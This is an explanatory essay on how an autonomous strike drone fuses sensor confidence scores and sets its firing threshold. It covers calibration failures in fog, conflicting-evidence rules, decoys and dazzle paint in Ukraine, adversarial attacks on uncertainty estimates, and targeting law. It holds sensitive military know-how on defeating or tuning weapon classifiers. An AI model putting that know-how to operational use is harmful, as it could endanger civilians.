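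$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. Multiplying the odds from two such scores gives 81, so the fused score is 81/82, or 0.988. The drone therefore engages even though neither sensor alone reaches 0.95. This is correct when the assumptions hold, because two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one.

In fog, perhaps only 70% of answers scored 0.90 are right. Two agreeing sensors with independent errors then justify odds of $(7/3)^2 = 5.4$, or a probability of 0.845. If the fog always misleads both sensors on the same vehicles, the second one adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.70. More sensors widen the gap:

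| Sensors agreeing at 0.90 | Fused score | True probability, independent errors | True probability, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.70 |

With three sensors, the fused score implies one error in 730 engagements, but the true rate is about one in 14 at best and three in ten at worst. Real sensors probably fall between these extremes, though even moderately shared errors remove most of the benefit of adding sensors. If a second sensor copies the first one's answer half the time and errs independently otherwise, two agreeing sensors are right 75% of the time.

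Fusion also lowers the score each sensor must reach before the drone acts. The threshold is 0.95 with one sensor, but only about 0.81 each with two and 0.73 each with three. The drone therefore acts on scores in a range that engineers may never have checked closely, because with a single sensor it would have abstained there.

In the town where one vehicle in ten is military, the fused score is too high even in clear weather, because both sensors were calibrated on equal numbers of each class. The fused score is still 0.988, but the true odds are 81/9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90.

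Engineers can recalibrate the fused score instead of each input. In the fog example, the correct temperature for the fused logit is 2.6 if the sensors' errors are independent and 5.2 if they are fully shared. A temperature fitted in clear weather would account for how much the errors overlap under those conditions, but fog can change both the overlap and the scores.

A more cautious rule averages the log-odds, using weights that add up to 1. Two scores of 0.90 then fuse to 0.90, and the drone holds fire. Kulkarni and Reddy use learned weights of this kind to combine two estimates of a target's direction within a single radar. The drawback is that agreement never raises the score above the higher input, even when the sensors' errors are independent.

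### Positions and inverse variances

The drone also needs to know where the vehicle is. Suppose two sensors estimate its position along a road as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with error variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ in square metres. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average uses weights proportional to the inverse variances:

$$x = v\left(\frac{x_1}{v_1}+\frac{x_2}{v_2}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{v_1}+\frac{1}{v_2}.$$

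When both variances are correct, $v$ is smaller than either, so even a poor sensor improves the estimate a little. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a noisier extra sensor can help modestly and also provides redundancy for detecting faults.

Now suppose that the infrared sensor reports a variance of 1 in fog when its true variance is 9, while a radar correctly reports 4. The infrared sensor gets a weight of 0.8 and the radar 0.2, and the software reports a fused variance of 0.8. The true variance is

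$$0.8^2\times 9 + 0.2^2\times 4 = 5.92.$$

The radar alone would have been more accurate, with a variance of 4. If the errors are normally distributed, the drone calculates a 95% probability that its position estimate is within 1.75 metres of the true position, but nearly half of its errors are larger than that.

The infrared sensor is still useful. With its correct variance of 9, it would get a weight of 0.31 and the fused variance would be 2.8, below the radar's 4. All of the harm comes from misstating its uncertainty. If the sensor reports a variance of 1, adding it makes the estimate worse than the radar alone whenever its true variance exceeds 6.

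### Covariance intersection

Inverse-variance weighting can also fail when every variance is correct. Suppose a drone sends its position estimate to a second drone, which passes it on until it returns to the first drone and is treated as a new measurement. If a single measurement with a variance of 4 is counted four times, the reported variance falls to 1, although the repeats add no information. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that tracking which sensor supplied which information quickly becomes impossible in a network of vehicles.

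Covariance intersection avoids the problem by using weights that add up to 1, much like the cautious rule for log-odds:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{\omega}{v_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{v_2}, \qquad 0\le\omega\le 1.$$

The software chooses the $\omega$ that gives the smallest $v$. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) compares independent fusion with covariance intersection using two estimates, each with a reported variance of 1. Independent fusion gives a variance of 0.5, whereas covariance intersection gives 1, which is right if the estimates share all their errors. If they share none, the result is too cautious, and *State Estimation* (2026) describes this pessimism as the method's main drawback.

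Covariance intersection helps more in two dimensions, when each sensor is accurate where the other is not. A camera typically measures direction well and distance badly, and a radar often does the reverse. Suppose the camera has a variance of 1 sideways and 16 in distance, and the radar has 16 sideways and 1 in distance. Covariance intersection gives 1.9 in both directions, which is twice the 0.94 from fusion that assumes independent errors but far below the 16 each sensor has in its weaker direction. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation.

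This method protects only against unknown correlation. Forsling and colleagues stress that its guarantee requires each reported variance to be at least as large as the true one. They also give a one-dimensional example with reported variances of 1 and 4, the same as in the fog example. The smallest $v$ comes from $\omega = 1$, so the software keeps the estimate with variance 1 and discards the other. In the fog, the drone would therefore rely entirely on the infrared sensor and report a variance of 1. The true variance would be 9, compared with 5.92 for ordinary weighting, so the method does worst here even though it was designed for caution.

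If engineers raised the infrared sensor's reported variance to 9 in fog, covariance intersection would select the radar. But they can only do this if they have measured the sensor's error in fog and the drone can detect fog.

### Dempster's rule and conflicting sources

Evidential networks divide their output between the classes and ignorance, and outputs of this kind have their own fusion rules. In Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, a source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of classes. Mass on the set of all classes represents ignorance. An evidential network with evidence $e_k$ and strength $S$ puts a mass of $e_k/S$ on each class $k$ and the rest, its uncertainty $u$, on the set of all classes.

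Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of two sources and keeps the products for sets that overlap:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-C}\sum_{X\cap Y=A} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y), \qquad C = \sum_{X\cap Y=\emptyset} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y).$$

$C$ is the conflict, the total product mass on pairs of hypotheses that cannot both be true. Dividing by $1-C$ removes this conflict from the result. With two classes and no ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as adding log-odds, so two scores of 0.90 again become 0.988.

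Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 that this can fail badly when sources conflict. In a version for the drone, the infrared network assigns 0.99 to "civilian vehicle" and 0.01 to "military truck", while the camera's network assigns 0.99 to "armoured carrier" and 0.01 to "military truck". Only "military truck" has a nonzero value from both networks, and the product is 0.0001. The conflict is 0.9999, so dividing the product by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. The drone engages the target as a military truck with complete certainty, although each network assigned that class only 0.01.

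In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, written in the 1980s, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue that some pieces of evidence should not be combined at all, for instance when one source gives mass to an answer that the other rules out completely. Here, the camera gives mass to "civilian vehicle", which the other source rules out. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) defends the rule by interpreting the masses as conditional, so Zadeh's restriction does not apply.

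Much of the fault seems to lie with the inputs. Suppose each network moves 0.01 from its top answer to the other network's top answer. Dempster's rule then gives "civilian vehicle" and "armoured carrier" 0.497 each and "military truck" only 0.005, and the drone holds fire. The absurd result requires each network to give the other's top answer exactly zero, which is the most extreme form of overconfidence.

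Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, change the rule instead. Simple averaging of the two sources gives 0.495 to each favourite, but leaves the stated uncertainty at zero, as if the sensors had agreed. Their method first measures how strongly the sources disagree, counting only disagreement between confident sources:

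$$D = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_{1k}-p_{2k}|\;(1-u_1)(1-u_2).$$

It then multiplies all the class masses by $\eta = 1-D$, moves the remainder to ignorance, and averages across the sensors. In Zadeh's example, $D$ is 0.99, so each sensor's top class gets 0.005, ignorance gets 0.99, and the drone abstains. A softer discount lowers the ignorance to 0.69, so engineers still have to decide how much a given conflict should reduce the class masses.

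To test this, they replaced one input with that of an example from another class and checked whether the fused uncertainty was higher for these mismatched examples. On one set of everyday objects, the method ranked mismatched examples as more uncertain than matched ones practically every time, compared with 72% for Dempster's rule. On a set of scene photographs, its rate was only 53%, close to guessing, because the networks were uncertain from the start and so their predictions never conflicted strongly.

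Discounting also depends on the evidential uncertainties being meaningful, which the theorem of Shen and colleagues gives reason to doubt. It can also reduce the weight of the wrong sensor, because it multiplies each sensor's mass by one agreement factor for every other sensor, so a sensor that contradicts many others loses the most. Suppose fog misleads two sensors in the same way and a third is right, with a conflict of 0.9 between the third and each of the others. The two wrong sensors each keep a tenth of their mass, while the correct one keeps a hundredth.

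### Infrared and visible cameras in an anti-drone system

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, August 2026) tested such fusion on the military problem of detecting hostile drones, using 318 pairs of infrared and visible-light videos. A separate detector for each camera estimated whether a drone was present, drew a box around it and gave a variance for the box. The software fused the presence estimates by discounting conflict. The two pictures were not aligned, so it could not average the boxes and instead took the one with the lower variance.

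Accuracy here combines the overlap between predicted and true boxes with a penalty for missed drones. In thermal crossover, the drone and its background have nearly the same temperature, so they blend together in the infrared image.

| Measure on test videos | Infrared | Visible | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all videos | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.670 |
| Accuracy, hardest thermal crossover | 0.395 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
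| ECE, all videos | 8.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| ECE, hardest thermal crossover | 21.8% | 14.1% | 17.8% |
| Frames without a drone recognised as such | 89% | 94% | 69% |

Fusion improved accuracy in every condition. It did not improve calibration over the visible camera alone, and in the hardest crossover it made calibration worse, because both cameras did badly there and the average included the more overconfident one.

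The fused system also raised more false alarms, reporting a drone in 31% of empty frames, against 11% and 6% for the single cameras. These figures probably do not come from exactly the same frames, because a fused false alarm requires at least one camera to raise one, and the two single rates add up to only 17%. The labels for the two cameras disagree in about 5% of frames, which may explain the discrepancy. Some increase still makes sense, because a camera that finds nothing is treated as having no information, so it cannot contradict the other camera's false alarm. This choice is defensible for an air-defence system, where a missed drone may be worse than a false alarm, but it would be wrong for a drone that must not fire at civilians.

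Discounting for conflict produced practically the same results as plain evidential averaging and simple averaging, because conflict never exceeded about one ten-millionth. Drones were present in 94% to 99% of frames, so the detectors nearly always agreed, and treating a miss as ignorance removed most of the remaining conflict. The planned abstention rule also had no effect, because the fused uncertainty never rose above 0.046 on frames where the system could report a drone, and the lowest limit Suttorp and colleagues tried was 0.05.

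A box's variance should be high when the box is badly placed. For the visible camera, a randomly chosen bad box had a higher variance than a randomly chosen good one 75% of the time. For the infrared camera, it was 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The infrared camera's average variance was 0.022 for good boxes and 0.030 for bad ones, compared with 0.025 and 0.050 for the visible camera. When both cameras' boxes are bad, inverse-variance weighting will therefore tend to give more weight to the infrared one, because its variance rises less for bad boxes.

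The difference between the cameras was about the same for small, medium and large targets, which suggests that low resolution was not the cause. Suttorp and colleagues suspect that thermal images contain too little texture for the network to learn when it is wrong, but they did not test this. In low light, where the infrared camera located drones best, its presence uncertainty tended to be lower when its bounding boxes were less accurate.

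### Learned fusion when a sensor fails

A network can learn how much weight to give each sensor. Suttorp and colleagues trained a small one, with about 100 parameters, that took both detectors' presence estimates and output a weight for each. It matched the fixed rules' accuracy of 0.670, but its scores separated correct presence decisions from incorrect ones slightly less well.

Such a gate bases its weights only on the detectors' outputs. If the infrared detector outputs the same 0.90 in fog as in clear weather, the gate assigns it the same weight, even though the score is less reliable in fog. Bezirganyan and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method, which learns one reliability value for each sensor and class and then keeps these values fixed in use. If the method learned a high value for a camera in the desert, it would still use that value in snow.

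A fusion network that receives the images or their internal features has more information to use, because fog changes those even when the score stays high. The satellite model in *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds*, whose scores remained reliable under cloud, works this way. Engineers can also blank out one sensor at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. This prepares the drone for a dead camera, but not necessarily for one that still delivers plausible but misleading images, a failure that an adversary can cause deliberately.

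### Adapting several sensors

Bad conditions often affect only one of a system's sensors, and test-time adaptation for several sensors builds on this observation. *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration* gives the example of a self-driving car, where wet ground after rain mainly disturbs the lidar and darkness mainly disturbs the cameras. If the software adapts equally for both sensors, it may worsen how it processes data from the unaffected one.

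The method keeps a running average and spread of the internal features for each class, separately for each sensor and for the combination. Each new batch of unlabelled data contributes 10% to the updated values. The method then compares the sensors' class predictions to identify which sensor is still reliable, and trains the other sensor's features to move towards the reliable sensor's features, which are left unchanged. In tests on videos with either the picture or the sound degraded, it classified more accurately than earlier methods.

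Once the procedure has adjusted the drone's camera predictions to match those of the infrared sensor, their agreement is no longer independent evidence, and adding their log-odds counts the same evidence twice. If the software picks the wrong sensor as the reliable one, it also pulls the working sensor's predictions towards the error. READ, an earlier method, gives confident predictions more influence and noisy ones less, which helps only if the failing sensor is also the less confident one.

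### Whether more sensors make a weapon safer

The usual argument for more sensors is that one can compensate when another fails. The anti-drone study supports this argument for accuracy, since the fused system beat both single cameras in every condition tested. But a weapon with a fixed threshold also depends on the confidence score, and the study found that the fused system's score was no more reliable than the better camera's.

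A second sensor can add mistaken engagements if it can cause the drone to fire, but not if it can only prevent it from firing. When the drone adds the sensors' log-odds, two scores of 0.90 make it fire, though neither would alone. If the rule instead requires each sensor to reach 0.95 separately, an extra sensor can never add an engagement. Suppose each sensor wrongly gives 10% of civilian vehicles in fog a military score of at least 0.95. Under this rule, the drone engages 1% of them if the errors are independent and 10% if they are fully shared, so it is never worse than with one sensor. If either sensor were enough to trigger an engagement, the figures would be 19% and 10%. Requiring both sensors reduces coverage, because the drone also holds fire whenever one is blinded.

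A second sensor also makes it possible to check for errors without labels, by comparing the two sensors' outputs. If each sensor is right on 90% of vehicles in clear weather, with independent errors and two classes, they agree on 82% of vehicles. If fog lowers both accuracies to 70%, agreement falls to 58%, and the drone can detect this drop even if all the scores stay high. For positions, the squared difference between the infrared and radar estimates should average 5 according to their reported variances, but in the fog example it averages 13. Neither comparison shows which sensor is faulty. The check also fails when the sensors share errors. If fog makes both sensors misclassify exactly the same vehicles, their agreement rises from 82% to 100%.

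## When the adversary changes its behaviour

Fog affects all vehicles, regardless of where the network is weakest, but an opponent can search for those weaknesses by choosing what to change, watching how the drones react and repeating whatever works. To protect a real tank, the opponent only has to push the score below 0.95. To make the drone waste a munition on a dummy or hit a civilian vehicle, it has to find cases in which the network gives a wrong answer with a score above 0.95. If one plywood launcher draws a strike, the opponent can build fifty more to the same plan, so that a mistake that was rare in testing becomes common in use. The opponent also knows which of its launchers are plywood, so it has labels that the drone's engineers lack.

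### A different mix of objects

The simplest change is a prior probability shift, like the drone's move to a town where one vehicle in ten is military, except that here the opponent picks the proportions. If the network's probabilities were calibrated under the old class shares, Bayes' rule corrects them for the new ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the formula:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,w_y}{\sum_{k}P_{\text{old}}(k\mid x)\,w_k}, \qquad w_y=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

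Suppose engineers train a version of the drone's network to tell real targets from decoys, using equal numbers of each, and the opponent then sets out decoys until they make up nine objects in ten. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for targets and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for decoys, so a score of 0.95 for "target" falls as far as it did in that town:

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.2}{0.95\times 0.2+0.05\times 1.8}=\frac{0.19}{0.28}\approx 0.68.$$

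The uncorrected score would have to be 0.994 for the true probability to be 0.95. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs this correction.

The relevant share of dummies is their share among the objects the drone sees. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons placed in plain view near much better hidden real ones. If there are five of each, and the drone spots every dummy but only one real launcher, five of the six objects it sees are dummies. A score of 0.95 for a real launcher then corresponds to a probability of 0.79 that the launcher is real.

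The drone has no labels in flight, so it has to estimate the new shares of targets and decoys from the network's classifications. Suppose that in tests the network classified 90% of targets and 10% of decoys as targets. If it now classifies 18% of objects as targets, the share $r$ of real targets follows from $0.9r+0.1(1-r)=0.18$, which gives $r=0.1$. Other methods use the network's scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that these scores often need recalibrating first because classifiers tend to be overconfident.

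Such estimates assume that each class still looks the same, as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states. An opponent can break that assumption by building better decoys. Suppose the network now labels half of the decoys as targets. If nine in ten objects are decoys, it labels 54% of all objects as targets, and the same equation puts the share of real targets at 0.55. The correction then raises a score of 0.95 to 0.96, although only one in six of the objects labelled as targets is real. A cautious design would therefore let the correction lower a target's score but never raise it. Even with this rule, if the opponent removes the decoys overnight and the drone still corrects for them, it scores real targets at 0.68 and holds fire.

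### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys on a large scale, but the reports contain little about automated recognition. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drone swarms Russia launched at Ukraine. These foam and wooden aircraft carry a lens that gives them roughly the radar signature of an armed drone, so they test air defences rather than cameras looking at vehicles. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), from the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes a drone operator's screen on which only two targets are real and the rest are heat traps, plywood dummies and false transmitters. This is one side's account, and it describes a human operator sorting the targets.

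In November 2026, the Ukrainian agency behind УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) reported that Russian troops were building false firing positions with mannequins. According to the agency, the purpose was to distract drones that use machine vision, but the effect is unknown. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys, proposes that decoys affect automated classifiers but says he has not observed this. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to label a known fake correctly. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that every drone still needed at least one human operator in July. These cases therefore show that armies deliberately change the mix of objects, but they provide no error rate for a network working alone.

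### New paint and new uses

An opponent can also change how a class of object looks. In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, suggests that enough distortion could keep recognition of a truck below the level required for a strike. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, quoted in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says the paint makes the trucks look unlike those in the training data.

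If the paint lowers a truck's score from 0.97 to 0.80, the drone abstains. This is a success for the opponent, but it endangers no civilian. But the score may not fall, because networks can give very high scores to strange inputs. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs may also miss the stripes.

Evidence that the paint works is thin. In United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, a Ukrainian commander says his drones will hit the trucks anyway, but he has an obvious interest in claiming this. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) also doubts that the stripes affect modern algorithms. Paint does little against a thermal camera. The best support for the general idea comes from the car tyres that Russia began laying on its bombers in 2023. Newdick quotes Schuyler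 Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Moore gave no figures, and trouble identifying a plane could mean either a low score or a confident wrong answer.

Engineers can retrain the network on striped trucks. Humphreys expects this to take thousands of images and expects any one pattern to work only briefly, after which the opponent can repaint. Newdick adds that a drone could be trained to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warns that a system trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Retraining to counter the paint would then have introduced confident errors that put civilians at risk.

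A change of use, such as militias hiding guns in covered pickups, is harder to handle because the images stay the same. Suppose engineers relabel pictures of these pickups and retrain the network. If 96% of the covered pickups in a district are now military, a calibrated network scores them 0.96 and the drone engages. The militias then switch to other vehicles and leave the pickups to farmers. The score remains 0.96, but almost every engagement now hits a civilian. Someone has to find out who is driving the pickups to detect this, because neither recalibration on the old labels nor any amount of unlabelled video can reveal it.

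### Images altered to mislead

Researchers have studied a third kind of change much more closely, in which someone makes small alterations to an image, often invisible to people, to mislead a network. The earliest studies altered images to change the predicted class. Some researchers hoped that uncertainty estimates would expose the altered images, since these are unlike natural ones.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this hope on four networks that output Dirichlet distributions, including the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a measure of how well that network's certainty identified right answers fell from 98% to 57% under a weak attack and to 10% under a stronger one. Part of this drop is due to lower accuracy, because the measure falls when fewer answers are right. A second test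 without that problem used the network's uncertainty to tell altered images from untouched ones, and the network scored between 42% and 49%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Attacks aimed directly at the uncertainty also made photographs of house numbers pass as familiar images. Training on attacked images made the networks more reliable on either familiar or unfamiliar images, but not on both.

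Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, left every predicted class unchanged and disturbed only the confidence, lowering it for right answers and raising it for wrong ones. An operator who monitors accuracy would notice nothing. The table gives selective risk on ImageNet, averaged over all levels of coverage, for attacks of equal nominal strength prepared without access to the network itself:

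| Network and score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, one network | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| ResNet50, ensemble of five | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| MobileNetV2, one network | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 runs | 9.5% | 21.3% |

The ensemble's figure was 18.2% when the attacker worked only from other network designs, so keeping the design secret helped. Larger ensembles resisted better than smaller ones, but ten dropout runs did as well as thirty. A network trained specifically to abstain also fared badly on CIFAR-10 at 78% coverage, where an attacker with full access raised the share of errors among its accepted answers from 0.7% to as much as 8.3%. Galil and El-Yaniv count it as a weakness of the method that the attacker has to know the true classes, but an army disguising its own vehicles would already know them.

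Later work confirmed the danger and found mixed results for the usual defence, adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised a standard network's calibration error on ImageNet from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted class. An adversarially trained network's error rose only from 9.0% to 13.5%. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network had an error of 20.7% before any attack, higher than the standard network's 18.8% under the most damaging attack. Galil and El-Yaniv had found no significant benefit from adversarial training, but they measured ranking, not calibration.

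Attackers can also push scores down. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) includes attacks that make a network underconfident without changing its answers, and describes such manipulation as hard to detect. Used against the drone, such an attack would protect real targets by keeping every score below 0.95.

The most direct test of abstention is *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026). They compared six established forms of adversarial training on CIFAR images and found that higher accuracy under attack did not reliably bring better uncertainty estimates. In one comparison, networks trained with three strong methods could answer for only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping errors to at most 5% of the answers given. The networks classified 50% to 55% of all the attacked images correctly, so they could have answered for 53% to 58% if their uncertainty estimates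 had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

Their own method trains an evidential network to keep its evidence stable when an image is altered. It gave the best overall balance of accuracy and ranking, and substantially raised coverage at the same risk. Without the stabilising step, accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images fell from 72% to 20%. The result may not carry over easily to other designs, because Pandey and colleagues found that adversarial training of evidential networks can become ineffective if engineers choose the wrong strength for the penalty on wrong-class evidence.

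These experiments alter pixels directly. Someone painting a truck cannot control each pixel at every distance, angle and time of day, so the laboratory attacks are harder to reproduce in the field. But the painter can also make clearly visible changes.

### Why calibration gives no bound

No single experiment compares all these estimators. Ensembles performed better than single networks in the 2021 tests, dropout helped slightly, and ordinary evidential networks did poorly in the 2020 tests. The evidential network with adversarial training performed best in the 2026 benchmark, which did not include ensembles. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks seems the most promising choice for the drone, but the evidence for it is indirect, and none of the methods kept its scores reliable under attack.

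Average-case calibration could not have provided such protection, because it describes a population of images and the opponent changes the population. Let $e$ be the share of errors among accepted answers in the tests, and suppose the opponent can make any accepted image at most $B$ times as common among accepted images as it was there. The most that the tests can guarantee is

$$\text{selective risk in use} \le \min(1,\,B\,e).$$

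In the earlier hypothetical test, 12 of 400 answers above 0.95 were wrong, so $e$ is 0.03. With $B = 10$, the risk can reach 30%, and from $B = 34$ the formula allows an error on every engagement. An opponent who mass-produces one successful decoy can exceed any such limit. If the tests never included that kind of decoy, no finite $B$ exists.

A guarantee has to cover the worst input instead. Emde and colleagues define the certified calibration error as the largest ECE that altering each image by at most a distance $R$ could cause, and they approximate it. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the approximate error was 11% at a distance of 0.05 and 49% at 0.5. Training aimed at calibration reduced the second figure to 41%. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to shifting every colour value in these small images by about 2 of its 255 steps. *CalCErt* (2026) bounds the error separately for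 each range of scores, without retraining, and reports usable bounds on 11 medical image tasks. Separate bounds suit the drone's rule better because only scores of 0.95 and above lead to an engagement. Both certificates cover only small changes to the pixels of known images, and zebra stripes or a plywood launcher are far outside that range.

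## Choosing the confidence threshold for a weapon

Someone has to decide why the drone fires at a score of 0.95 and not at 0.90 or 0.99. Decision theory derives the number from two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the network's answer is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong engagement and $c_a$ the cost of abstaining, and suppose a right engagement costs nothing. Engaging then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$, so the drone should engage when

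$$p \ge 1-\frac{c_a}{c_w}.$$

Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, sets the confidence threshold by how bad a wrong engagement is compared with holding fire. If a wrong engagement is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 implies that it is only 20 times as bad.

Here are the total costs for the 1,000 invented vehicles from the earlier abstention example. Holding fire costs 1, and every action counts as an engagement:

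| Threshold | Times it holds fire | Wrong engagements | Total cost if an error costs 20 | Total cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 150 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 42 | 1,140 | 4,500 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 840 | 1,800 |
| 0.99 | 800 | 3 | 860 | 1,100 |
| never fires | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the loss from an error is 20, the threshold of 0.95 gives the lowest total loss of these, as expected from Chow's rule. If the loss is 100, the threshold under the rule is 0.99, but never firing would give a lower total loss. Three of the 200 answers scored at least 0.99 are wrong, which is 1.5%, above the 1% limit under the rule. Chow's rule applies to the true probability of being right, and the drone has only the score. In the earlier fog example, answers scored 0.95 were right 75% of the time. If the loss from an error is 20, engaging on such an answer gives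 an average loss of 5, five times the loss from holding fire.

Canal and colleagues point out that for a single decision of this kind, the scores need to be calibrated only near the threshold, because the decision depends only on which side of it a score falls. A low ECE over all scores is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient.

A threshold on the highest score also gives all errors the same weight. Suppose that engaging a civilian vehicle has a loss of 100, holding fire has a loss of 1, and confusing two kinds of military vehicle has no loss. If the probabilities for an image are 0.60 for tank, 0.395 for armoured carrier and 0.005 for civilian, the expected loss from firing is 0.5, so the drone should fire although the top score is far below 0.95. If they are 0.96 for tank and 0.04 for civilian, the expected loss from firing is 4, so the drone should hold fire although the top score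 is above 0.95. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of "civilian" would give the right decision in both cases.

People have to judge the costs, because training data can't supply them, and the judgement changes with the situation. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, the cost of holding fire might be 10 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90. If the vehicle is parked beside a market, the cost of a wrong engagement might be 1,000, which raises the threshold to 0.999. A threshold fixed at the factory uses the same cost ratio in both situations.

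### How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the military objectives. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy. They must also do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts the rule of distinction as customary law. Its Law of War Manual used to deny that the two provisions on doubt were customary law, but since a revision in July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

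None of these rules contains a number. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, explain that the protocol's drafters left the permissible degree of doubt unsettled. Read literally, the provisions forbid an attack if there is any doubt, but armies have never fought that way. The British military manual requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian only when there is "substantial doubt", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. That policy concerns people rather than vehicles, and Britain did not write it for autonomous weapons. American rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" about a target. In 2013, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, as a matter of policy rather than law.

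Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law sets no single threshold, and that a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. They express this as

$$V_{DE}\,P_{DE} > V_{UH}\,P_{UH},$$

where $V_{DE}$ is the value of the desired effect, $V_{UH}$ the weight given to unintended harm to civilians or their property, and each $P$ the corresponding probability. $P_{DE}$ combines the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the strike destroys it, and the degree to which its destruction achieves the aim. $P_{UH}$ combines the chance of misidentification with the chance of destruction.

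If the strike is equally likely to destroy either kind of vehicle, and destroying a real target fully achieves the aim, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{DE}}.$$

This is close to Chow's rule, except that holding fire loses something only if the vehicle is a target. If the harm weighs 20 times as much as the military gain, $p$ must exceed 0.952. If the enemy has a spare vehicle that halves the gain, $p$ must exceed 0.976.

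Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values, and they leave the decision to a reasonable commander. When a drone compares a score with 0.95, the decision is mechanical and uses values that somebody fixed before the flight.

Two other scholars, whose views Schmitt and Schauss summarise, want firmer standards. Geoffrey Corn borrows tiers of proof from American constitutional law. He would require reasonable suspicion to attack ordinary military equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who take part in the fighting. Adil Haque, who writes about attacks on people, would require in every case that the evidence for the person being a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence against. The required certainty rises quickly from that minimum as the target's military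 value falls, because Haque considers mistakenly killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss reply that their balancing fits existing law better than Corn's tiers or Haque's moral philosophy.

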